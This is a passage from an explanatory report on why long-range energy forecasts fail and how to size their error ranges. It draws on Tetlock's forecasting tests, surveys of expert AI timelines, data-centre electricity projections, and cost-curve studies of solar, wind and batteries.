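| Brier score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score for always stating the base rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

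The base rate, the share of questions on which a change occurred, was 12% for nuclear weapons and 23% for borders. Nobody could have known those rates in advance, so making more accurate forecasts than those rates would give is a real achievement.

The nuclear specialists did so comfortably, and they also beat the generalists. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did in 2006.

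Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes, and errors grew with the horizon two and a half times as fast as in forecasts of nuclear proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues think it plausible that the difference comes from how well each subject is understood. Engineers know what a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, but political scientists have no comparable account of what makes a country break up. If so, long-range forecasts that depend on physics, such as how a dam will age, may be more reliable than those that depend on what a parliament will do.

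Averaging many people's probabilities also helped, most of all at 25 years. On both subjects, the simple average did better than most of the individuals.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, and specialist status was largely self-reported. The forecasters worked quickly, spending about a minute per country on the nuclear questions. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it, and 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock had also picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of predicting well, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

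The forecasters made 932 judgements about nuclear weapons at the 25-year horizon, but only three countries declared themselves nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists' lead holds when Tetlock and colleagues look only at those three, so it doesn't come just from predicting that Sweden and Brazil would not get the weapons. But being right about three countries is weak evidence of a general skill.

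Tetlock and colleagues also checked how different outcomes would have changed the scores. If Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on the separate question of whether one would occur, because in 1997 they had put the ten-year risk at 5% on average, while the others had put it at 13%.

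### How a small yearly risk adds up

The forecasters had to give the chance of an event happening at any time within a period, which can only rise as the period gets longer. If the chance in each year is *f*, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one such event in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

The formula subtracts the chance that nothing happens from 1. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, which is only meant to show the arithmetic and is not an estimate. The chance of no war is 0.99 over one year, 0.99 × 0.99 over two years, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 over a hundred years, so the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. People who add up the yearly risks instead get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

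If the invented country's energy ministry faced a 1% chance each year of a supply crisis on the scale of 1973, the chance of at least one between 2026 and 2060 would be 29%. A 34-year plan should therefore probably include such a crisis, even though each annual plan can safely ignore it.

Tetlock's forecasters partly understood this. Their 10- and 25-year estimates differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what the formula gives when applied to their own 5-year estimates. Adding up the risks gave a worse match, with an average difference of 10 points. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. But the formula is only a guide, because real risks change over time and one event can make the next more likely, as when one successful secession encourages another.

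In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, periods that end in 2047 and 2097. The specialists' estimates averaged 29% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, and the others' averaged 30% and 42%. These averages are so close that the groups' records so far do not help in choosing between them.

### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their test as a contest between two schools. Radical sceptics hold that long-range political forecasting is futile because tiny events can change the course of history and nobody can measure them well enough to predict the change. They attribute any forecaster's apparent skill to luck. Moderate meliorists agree that accuracy declines with time but think that how fast it declines depends on the subject. They argue that some systems tend to return to a stable state, and that people who understand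 such a system can say something useful about it decades ahead.

Meliorists can now cite systematic evidence of skill in forecasting 25 years ahead, rather than only anecdotes. Sceptics can reply that specialist knowledge made no difference on questions about borders, which were more than half of the total, and that Tetlock chose easy subjects in a quiet period.

Tetlock and colleagues complain that both schools can explain away almost any result, and propose that they place bets before the next study. A sceptic might predict that specialists will have no advantage, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale, and a meliorist might predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' actual advantage was 0.4, which misses the sceptic's prediction by four times the stated margin and the meliorist's by one and a third times. Tetlock and colleagues made up these bets after seeing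 the result, so the example shows how the method would work but doesn't settle the dispute.

This evidence provides a counterexample to the sceptics' claim, so the claim is too strong as a universal rule. It may still be right for most of what an energy ministry cares about, such as prices, laws and inventions, none of which the test covered.

The test also covered less than thirty years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the 5-, 10- and 25-year scores and extended it. On that curve, forecasts about borders become no better than always answering 50% just after the 50-year mark, while forecasts about nuclear weapons are still better than that after a century. But three points are very little evidence for a century of extrapolation, and always answering 50% is easy to beat when most of the changes asked about never happen.

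### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts can also be unstable long before anyone can check them. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

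An analyst who used that median in 2022 to forecast electricity demand in 2060 would have assumed that human-level AI would arrive only that year. The median in the next survey was thirteen years earlier, so the analyst would then have had to assume that human-level AI would already have existed for thirteen years by 2060. Energy forecasts had the same problem in the early 1980s, when the expected share of nuclear power fell sharply within a few years.

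The researchers also estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median estimate moved from 2164 to 2116. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 69-year gap between the median dates for tasks (2047) and jobs (2116) therefore suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording.

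The review describes the 2023 survey as the latest large one of its kind as of early 2026. A newer poll, which Sandle (2026) covers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, was about the pace of development. More than half of the researchers polled wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a more recent forecast. In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters predicted when more than half of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median answer was 2050. This is close to 2047, but the two figures don't confirm each other,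 because a panel may not agree that something exists until years after it first appears.

Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. The review puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median estimate of 2030 for the arrival of AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

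That organisation's forecasters changed their minds again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved the date earlier because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

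Recent results favour the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated it most, AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This makes 2060 look late, as every more recent estimate here already implied. The comparison is weaker evidence for any particular year, because a group that forecast 18 months well may not forecast ten years well.

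## Why can better models not remove the uncertainty?

Better models would have prevented some past errors. For example, a modeller can let technology respond to prices, which models like Hudson and Jorgenson's did not do. But a forecast for 2060 would still have other causes of error, however good the model was. The uncertainty from some of these causes will shrink over the next decade as evidence comes in, while the uncertainty from others will last until the event itself.

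### Relationships that change

Engineers can calculate a satellite's orbit precisely enough to run a global positioning system. Hodges and Dewar, the RAND researchers, asked what makes such predictions possible. Craig and colleagues report their answer, which is that a model can earn high confidence in its predictions only if the situation it describes has four properties:

1. People can observe it.
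2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. People can collect ample and accurate data about it.

Hodges and Dewar call a model validatable if the situation it describes meets four conditions. Orbital mechanics meets all four. Long-range energy models fail two, because the structure of an energy system changes over time and with conditions outside the model. According to Hodges and Dewar, a model that is not validatable will probably be imprecise, and nobody can quantify its errors, which means nobody can give its forecasts an error range.

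Energy data have gaps too, partly because companies keep some records private. Surveys could fill many of those gaps, but no survey done in the 2020s can show how households will behave in the 2060s. Models that can be validated also have limits, because chaos and quantum mechanics restrict prediction even when the underlying laws never change.

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, 1994) argues that nobody can demonstrate that a proposition is true except in a closed system. It gives the example of a person who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains, but is out when it rains. The promise was sincere, but it left out everything else that might happen that day, and an energy model leaves out far more.

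Some of this uncertainty could be resolved, however. When a relationship seems to change, the model may lack a variable. American energy use stopped rising in step with the economy after 1973, but people had presumably always been willing to buy more efficient equipment when energy became expensive, and had seldom had a reason to. A modeller can repair the relationship by adding this response to prices, but forecasting energy use in 2060 then requires energy prices for 2060, which nobody has. The modeller is now uncertain about an input instead of the model's structure, and can explain the past much better without being able to forecast much better.

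### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the trouble went deeper than modelling. His target was historicism, the belief that history develops by fixed principles towards a determinate end, as in Marx's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his argument, which in outline runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
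2. No society can scientifically predict what it will come to know.
3. Therefore no society can predict the future course of its history.

The argument depends on the claim about future knowledge, which is hard to dispute. Anyone who could have explained in 1960 exactly how to extract gas cheaply from shale would have invented the method rather than predicted it.

But the conclusion applies only to those parts of the future that depend on new knowledge, and the number of seventy-year-olds in 2060 mostly does not. It also does not rule out stating odds. And a forecaster may be able to predict the effects of inventions without knowing what the inventions will be. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that leading AI chips have delivered about 30% to 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year over the past decade. Someone who extended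 that trend in 2016 would have been roughly right about efficiency in 2026 without being able to design any of the chips.

Popper argued that a trend is not a law, because it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, and that it needs its own explanation before anyone can rely on it. He did not deny that trends are useful. The energy record supports both points. The Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to become cheaper and it did not, while solar panels and batteries, as Elder and colleagues note, have repeatedly improved faster than expected. The IEA notes that gains in chip efficiency are uneven and gradually slowing. So the uncertainty about what will be discovered cannot be reduced, but more data can somewhat narrow the uncertainty about how discoveries will affect costs.

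Popper also distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. This is close to the difference between a projection and a forecast. Natural science mostly produces conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent, and he argued that modern society is none of these. Popper was writing about revolutions, but his requirements overlap heavily with those in Hodges and Dewar's work on computer models.

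### Forecasts that people act on

People may act on an energy forecast and so change the outcome, whereas an astronomer's forecast has no effect on the moon. Craig and colleagues observe that a new technology is often developed because someone anticipates a market for it, in which case the forecast helps to make itself true. A warning can have the opposite effect if it leads people to prevent what it describes.

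Suppose that electricity demand in the invented country would reach 150 terawatt-hours in 2060 if nobody reacted to the forecast. The government has promised to subsidise efficient appliances if the forecast exceeds 130, and the subsidies save half a terawatt-hour for every terawatt-hour of forecast demand above that level. If the analyst publishes 150, the subsidies save 10, demand comes to 140, and the forecast is wrong because the analyst published it. The analyst can avoid this by looking for a figure *F* that remains correct after the government has responded:

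*F* = 150 − 0.5 × (*F* − 130), which gives *F* ≈ 143

A forecast that changes behaviour can therefore sometimes be right. The analyst has to know how strongly people will react to it, which is hard to work out but can be studied through ordinary research.

An abrupt reaction can make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose instead that parliament will ration electricity if the forecast exceeds 145, which would cut demand to 130, and will otherwise do nothing. Demand will then be 130 if the analyst publishes a figure above 145, and 150 if the analyst publishes 145 or less. Every figure will be wrong, even if the analyst knows everything about the country. The analyst can still publish two correct conditional projections, that demand will be 150 without rationing and 130 with it.

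Over 34 years there will be several governments, each reading different forecasts from different bodies. Nobody in 2026 can calculate how parliaments that voters have not yet elected will react to those forecasts.

### Political and price shocks

No amount of data would have allowed an energy modeller in 1970 to predict that Arab producers would impose an embargo in 1973, because a few people made that decision in response to a war that had not yet started. Uncertainty about the timing of such events is almost impossible to reduce. Their frequency is easier to estimate, and a planner can allow for a shock without knowing its date.

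People learn the frequency of rare events slowly. If a crisis has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, someone who watches for fifty years has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). An observer who saw none might reasonably conclude that such crises don't happen, while one who saw three would think them common.

Shocks also affect some quantities much sooner than others. The war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets in 2026 and quickly raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (IEA, 2026) still forecast that world demand for electricity would grow by 3.6% that year, faster than the year before. Total demand hardly reacted at first, but the effect may grow with time, since Americans took years to replace their equipment after 1973.

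Shocks can also spread in surprising ways. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war, and makers of advanced chips need helium to cool their machines, so the IEA now monitors helium to judge how many servers will reach data centres. Probably few models of electricity demand built in 2025 included helium as a variable.

### Small differences over long periods

If two analysts agree about everything except growth, which one puts at 1% a year and the other at 2%, the ratio of their forecasts after *T* years is (1.02 ÷ 1.01)^*T*. The higher forecast is about 10% above the lower one after 10 years and 48% above it after 40.

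Compounding only magnifies existing uncertainty about the growth rate, so reducing that uncertainty narrows the forecast too. An analyst who knew the average growth rate for the next 40 years to within a tenth of a percentage point would be off by only about 4% at the end. But nobody can measure the average for 2026 to 2066 in 2026, because it depends on the laws, inventions and shocks of those years. The past average can be a very poor guide. Dupree and West, for example, expected American energy use to keep growing at its earlier rate, but it did not.

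Over a long period, unusually good and bad years partly cancel out, but an error in the average growth rate compounds every year. The effect is largest for fast-moving technologies, because estimates of their growth differ by whole percentage points. For example, one reported range for annual improvement in chip efficiency includes both 30% and 40%. After ten years, chips would be about 14 times as efficient at the lower rate and 29 times at the higher, a difference of a factor of two. After 34 years, they would be roughly 7,500 and 93,000 times as efficient, a difference of a factor of twelve.

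### Many drivers at once

A forecast for 2060 depends on many uncertain things, which analysts call drivers: population, incomes, gas prices, the cost of batteries and so on. Elder and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why this matters. Suppose each driver follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and has about a 5% chance of ending more than two standard deviations from its central value (the standard deviation is a measure of typical spread). If there are *N* drivers and they are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends that far out is about

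1 − 0.954^*N*

This is the formula for a small yearly risk, with drivers in place of years. With 15 drivers, the chance is about even. A result beyond three standard deviations has a probability of only about 0.3% for each driver, but with 250 drivers the chance of at least one is again about even. Elder and colleagues consider 250 drivers fairly few for a complex system.

If each driver takes a low, central or high value with equal probability, two drivers give nine combinations, only one of which is central for both. Fifteen drivers give about 14 million combinations, and still only one is central for all of them. If low is 0, central is 0.5 and high is 1, the average distance of a combination from the centre is 0.33 with one driver, 0.68 with three and 4.08 with a hundred. A reference case that uses the best guess for every driver therefore describes a future in which nothing surprising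 happens, which is very unlikely.

Elder and colleagues call the exercise highly simplified. Many real drivers have limits or move together, and some barely affect the result. If fifteen drivers were perfectly correlated, they would behave like one, and the chance of an extreme value would fall to about 5%. Correlation also has a drawback, because drivers that move together push a forecast in the same direction.

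The experiment is also less informative about totals than about details. When a total is the sum of many small independent parts, errors in the parts tend to offset each other, so the central figure for the total can be quite good even though the central figures for the parts are mostly wrong. EIA's errors offset each other in a similar way when it projected too large an economy and too little energy use per dollar of output. The danger is greatest where one driver can change the whole system. Solar power was largely absent from energy models' projections at the turn of the century, and planners now treat it as central.

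Simplifying a model does not remove the uncertainty, because the uncertain drivers are part of the energy system itself. Leaving some of them out of the model only hides them. Elder and colleagues point out that adding detail also has drawbacks, because a bigger model has more room for coding mistakes and takes longer to run, which leaves less time to explore other assumptions.

### Electricity for AI

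Data centres, where companies train and run AI models, combine most of these difficulties. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's projections for 2030 have changed surprisingly little for such a fast-moving industry. Its central projection is 950 terawatt-hours, up from 945 a year earlier in *Energy demand from AI*. In November 2026, its Stated Policies Scenario put the figure at roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

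The reason is mostly physical. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten years. Memory-chip factories can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until the end of 2027. These bottlenecks limit what companies can build by 2030. Companies' plans are a much worse guide to what will be built. In December 2024, large projects waiting for a grid connection in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, totalled 63 gigawatts. By January 2026 the total had grown to over 230 gigawatts, compared with the state's record demand of 85.

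After 2030 the bottlenecks start to ease and the projections diverge. The IEA's 2025 cases for 2035 run from about 700 terawatt-hours, if companies adopt AI slowly, to more than 1,700, if they adopt it quickly and supply problems clear. Even though the IEA used one model for every case, and looked only ten years ahead, its highest figure is nearly two and a half times its lowest.

The IEA attributes the uncertainty to three fast trends: efficiency, the number of people using AI, and new capabilities that open up uses that need more energy. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the tenfold fall applied to all their work, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold. Had it grown twentyfold, electricity use would have doubled instead. Because efficiency gains and growth in work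 are both large and mostly offset each other, a moderate error in estimating either makes a large difference to the forecast of total demand.

For later decades, the analyst also has to estimate how fast AI will progress. Expert estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from the next few years to 2050 and beyond. If the early estimates are right, such systems would have had about thirty years by 2060 to change what people use computers for, how chips work and how fast economies grow. They would also be making discoveries, and Popper's argument applies to any scientific predictor, human or not. It is also unclear whether AI's wider effects would raise or lower energy demand. The IEA estimates that faster growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption.

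The present trend in data-centre demand leaves a wide range of possible outcomes for 2060. The 2025 projection had demand growing by around 15% a year to 2030. If it kept growing at that rate for another thirty years, it would rise from 950 terawatt-hours to about 63,000, twice the electricity the whole world is likely to use in 2030. If it levelled off, as in the IEA's lowest case, it would stay near 700. An analyst can rule out part of this range by asking where the power would come from. Analysts disagree about much of the rest, but events will help to settle that disagreement, and a forecast made in 2036 should be a good deal narrower. This is a reason to revise the forecast regularly, but later revisions don't help somebody who must sign a contract for a power station now.

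### What stays predictable

Some features of 2060 are much easier to predict because they depend on things that already exist or cannot change. The pensioners of that year have already been born, so the ministry's analyst can estimate their number far more accurately than the number of schoolchildren. Migration and death rates could still make the estimate wrong, but probably not by a factor of two.

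Long-lived equipment offers a similar advantage, though for less time than people tend to assume. If power stations last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, three-quarters of today's will remain after ten years, but only 15% after 34 years. If buildings last a century, about two-thirds will remain after 34 years. Even then, the analyst doesn't know how much people will use the equipment that remains. American coal plants, for example, ran less when gas became cheap.

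Physical limits stay valid longer than a model's other assumptions. No discovery will let a heater warm a house with less energy than thermodynamics requires. But a limit only rules out some levels of demand, and actual use may be far from it.

The IEA looks for reliable conclusions in what its scenarios have in common. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* reports that the need for energy services such as transport, heating and cooling rises in all of them as populations and incomes grow. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that energy use will rise at the same pace, and it has not done so in the United States since 2000.

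The list below ranks quantities from most to least predictable. The periods are rough judgements because the evidence for them comes from different decades and different kinds of test.

| Quantity | How long a forecast stays useful | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity of stored nuclear waste | Centuries or longer | The physical law does not change |
| Number of people over 40 | About 40 years | They are already alive, but some will migrate or die early |
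| Total energy use of a large country | 10 to 15 years | EIA's errors averaged about 4% at 10 to 13 years; four older forecasts were 30% to 90% too high after 21 to 37 years |
| Output from one fuel or technology | 5 to 10 years | Fuels replace one another; one official forecast of US nuclear capacity was twelve times too high |
| World electricity use by data centres | About 5 years | Bottlenecks restrain growth until 2030; the IEA's cases differ by a factor of 2.4 by 2035 |
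| Oil and gas prices | 1 to 2 years, often less | Shocks reach prices first; 1980 projections of the 1990 oil price were wrong by a factor of two to three |
| Date of a particular war, embargo or law | Hardly at all | A few people decide, often at short notice |

A quantity's place in the ranking also depends on the size of the area the forecast covers. The IEA warns that the delay or cancellation of a single giant data centre could transform the outlook in some regions, although it would barely change the world total. In the invented country, a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours, about 9% of the country's current electricity use.

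## How wide should the error range be, and how is it calculated?

The ministry's analyst forecast 150 terawatt-hours for 2060, with a range of 90 to 240. An analyst can calculate such a range from past variation in the quantity or from the errors of earlier forecasts. Researchers have tested both approaches, but only at horizons of about twenty years or less.

### Costs as a random walk

Technology costs tend to change by a percentage each year, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 100 to 50 is the same size as a fall from 10 to 5. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

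log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + shock

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The shocks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *K*. If *K* is 0.15, the cost in a typical year ends up roughly 15% above or below what it would have been with drift alone.

Forecasters more often draw a straight line through the logarithms of past values and treat any departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, departures last, so a shortage that raises the price of solar panels this year also raises the starting point for every later year. The possible error therefore grows the further ahead the forecast looks.

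To make a forecast, the analyst averages the yearly changes over the last *m* years and assumes that the average will continue. After *τ* years, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* in the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds one shock with variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so *τ* years contribute *K*²*τ*. This variance would remain even if the analyst knew the drift exactly.

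The *τ*²/*m* term comes from uncertainty about the drift, which the analyst estimates by averaging *m* noisy yearly changes. That average has a variance of *K*²/*m*. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large.

The two parts are equal when *τ* = *m*. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend contributes more than the future shocks. With 30 years of data, the shocks contribute 10 and the trend 3.3 at a horizon of 10 years. At 40 years, the shocks contribute 40 and the trend 53.

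Suppose that *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 30. At 10 years the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √13.3 ≈ 0.55. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, which is 1.07 either way in this case. The errors are in logarithms and *e*^1.07 ≈ 2.9, so the 95% range runs from the central value divided by 2.9 to the central value multiplied by 2.9.

At 40 years the standard deviation is 0.15 × √93.3 ≈ 1.45, and the factor is *e*^2.84 ≈ 17. With only ten years of data the factor would be about 64, which is a problem when forecasting young technologies because their records are short.

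If the technology costs 100 today and its drift is −0.10, or roughly 10% a year, the forecasts are:

| Years ahead | Central value | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 13 to 108 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 0.11 to 31 |

Under the formula, the cost is more likely to have fallen after 40 years than after 10, because the drift accumulates faster than the noise. The ten-year range includes a small rise, while the top of the forty-year range is less than a third of today's cost. A very wide range can therefore support a firm conclusion about direction, but only if the underlying drift stays the same for 40 years. American forecasters around 1970 also had decades of steady growth in energy use to extrapolate, but that growth then slowed.

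### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in each record, they forecast later costs using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The fit is reassuring because one value matches twenty horizons, but they chose it after seeing the errors, and averaging estimates taken directly from the cost records gave only 0.25.

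Using the value of 0.63 widens the range in the worked example from a factor of 2.9 to a factor of 4.2 at 10 years, and from 17 to 48 at 40 years. The range given by the plain formula is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Later solar panel prices allow a check against data that Farmer and Lafond did not have. They started from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and a drift of −0.10, which gives a central forecast of about $0.30 for 2023. The actual price was about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* by Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026). That is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but solar is also the technology people would choose to make the method look good.

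The choice of technologies is the main weakness of the larger test. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 products, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, and nuclear costs rose. A forecaster in 1965 could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded. Even the 53 technologies that improved tended to progress more slowly than forecast at the longer horizons, and few records were long enough to test those horizons.

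### Wright's law

A general form of Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips, holds that cost falls steadily over time. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft, holds instead that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles.

Suppose a battery costs 100 and each doubling of the total number made cuts the cost by 20%. The cost falls to 64 after two doublings and to 33 after five. A cost forecast for 2060 therefore requires an estimate of how many batteries the world will have made by then.

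Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) worked out error ranges for this law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and tested them on 51 products. They assumed in the tests that future production was known, so their method projects the range in which the cost should fall if the world builds a given amount. Such a projection becomes a forecast only when it is combined with a forecast of deployment that has its own error range.

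The error formula has the same two parts as before, but uncertainty about the trend now depends on how fast production grows. If cumulative production grew steadily in the past and grows half as fast in future, the *τ*²/*m* part shrinks to a quarter. The range then looks narrower, but only because the analyst assumed slower growth.

Past data can hardly show which law is right. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and both laws fit equally well. Lafond and colleagues found that production of most products has grown in this smooth way, so the two laws give similar forecasts.

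The laws give different forecasts once growth slows, as it must for solar and wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates the two would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if cost falls with time, and $12 to $15 in plausible decarbonisation scenarios if it falls with production. At least to 2050, the choice of law matters less than the uncertainty within each forecast.

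The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters more to governments, because subsidising solar panels makes later panels cheaper under Wright's law, while under Moore's law they would have become cheaper anyway. The correlation between cost and production doesn't show which law is right, since cheaper products also sell better. Lafond and colleagues deliberately set that problem aside, and they cite studies in which technologies improved a great deal while production experience hardly grew.

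### What would a fast energy transition cost?

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied Wright's law with error ranges to the whole energy system in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They fitted the law to cost and production records for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Fossil fuel prices have shown no clear trend for 140 years, so they modelled these prices as fluctuating around a long-run average.

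Way and colleagues then compared three scenarios running to 2070. Fossil fuels largely disappear by about 2050 in the Fast Transition scenario and by about 2070 in the Slow Transition, but continue to dominate in the No Transition. Every scenario supplies the same energy services, which grow by 2% a year. They simulated many possible cost paths for each scenario and totaled the costs.

The Fast Transition was cheaper than No Transition in about 80% of the simulations. The expected saving, without counting any benefit from a cooler climate, was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $5 trillion at 5%. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future money. A fourth scenario, in which nuclear power replaced most fossil fuels, cost about $25 trillion more than No Transition at the 1.4% rate.

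The cost ranges behind these totals are wide. In the Fast Transition, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour, a factor of 20.

Way and colleagues had good reason to distrust the usual alternative, scenarios from modelling teams. They examined 2,905 scenarios from nine teams for how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no scenario reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Many of the models also assumed a floor below which the cost of solar power could never fall, and actual costs fell below several of these floors.

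The scenarios take deployment as given, so the 80% describes uncertainty about costs if the world builds what the Fast Transition requires, not the probability that it will. Way and colleagues say they do not forecast deployment. They argue that the scenario is feasible because it continues existing growth rates for about another decade, but they also expect it to need supportive policies. A minister can reasonably use their result to argue for building faster, but not as a forecast of energy costs in 2050.

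Critics also point out that a solar panel's cost per unit of electricity ignores the need for power at night. Way and colleagues meet much of this objection by including batteries, hydrogen-based fuels for longer gaps and a bigger grid. Grid spending in 2050 is about $670 billion a year in the Fast Transition and $530 billion in No Transition, but the whole system still costs less in the Fast Transition, at about $5.9 trillion against $6.3 trillion. The difference is about 6% in a year almost three decades after publication, so the 2050 figure by itself is weak evidence that the Fast Transition would be cheaper.

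Repeating the analysis with Moore's law in place of Wright's led to similar conclusions, which therefore depend little on whether production drives costs down. The long horizon remains a problem, because the forecasts run for about 50 years and the tests behind them cover at most 20.

### Costs since 2022

Newer data support the forecast for solar power better than the one for wind. Baumgärtner and Farmer, who was also one of Way's co-authors, collected about 20,000 cost figures, covering solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68. They split the investment cost into the main equipment and everything else, such as cabling, installation and permits.

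For solar power, both parts of the cost have fallen by about 12% a year. For wind, the cost of turbines has fallen by 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of records. If that continues, the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. The median forecast for wind in 2050 is $43, about five times the forecast for solar.

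Way and colleagues had written that they knew of no empirical evidence for floor costs, but there is now some for wind. It comes from a trend, not a physical limit, so a change in how companies install turbines could remove the floor. Extrapolating the total cost of wind power gives a steady decline, while extrapolating each part of the cost separately gives a curve that flattens out. The formula for the error range doesn't account for the choice between these methods.

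Global averages can also mislead a national ministry, since costs differ between countries by about a factor of ten. The cost of a unit of solar electricity is roughly

(investment × yearly recovery rate + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly output

where the recovery rate is the share of the investment that the owner must earn back each year, including interest. Suppose that a solar farm in the invented country costs $800 per kilowatt, needs $8 a year for upkeep and produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt. At a recovery rate of 7%, its electricity costs about $43 per megawatt-hour. At 14% it costs $80. Baumgärtner and Farmer found rates from 5% to 20% in 2023. The rates had drifted down for about three decades, then rose sharply with interest rates after 2022. An analyst who forecasts only the price of panels will miss this source of uncertainty entirely.

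### Ranges built from past forecast errors

A random walk needs only the history of the quantity. If an agency has published forecasts for long enough, an analyst can instead use the errors in those forecasts. The analyst collects every past forecast made, for example, five years ahead, calculates how far each one missed, and puts the same spread around the new five-year forecast. This spread reflects every cause of past error, including unidentified faults in the model.

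In *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) explain why a range based on past forecast errors is often safer than one calculated from the forecasting model itself. The model's formula is valid only if the model is correct, and when it isn't, the range tends to be too narrow. The model's errors in fitting old data are not a good substitute for past forecast errors, because forecasts of new data usually miss by more.

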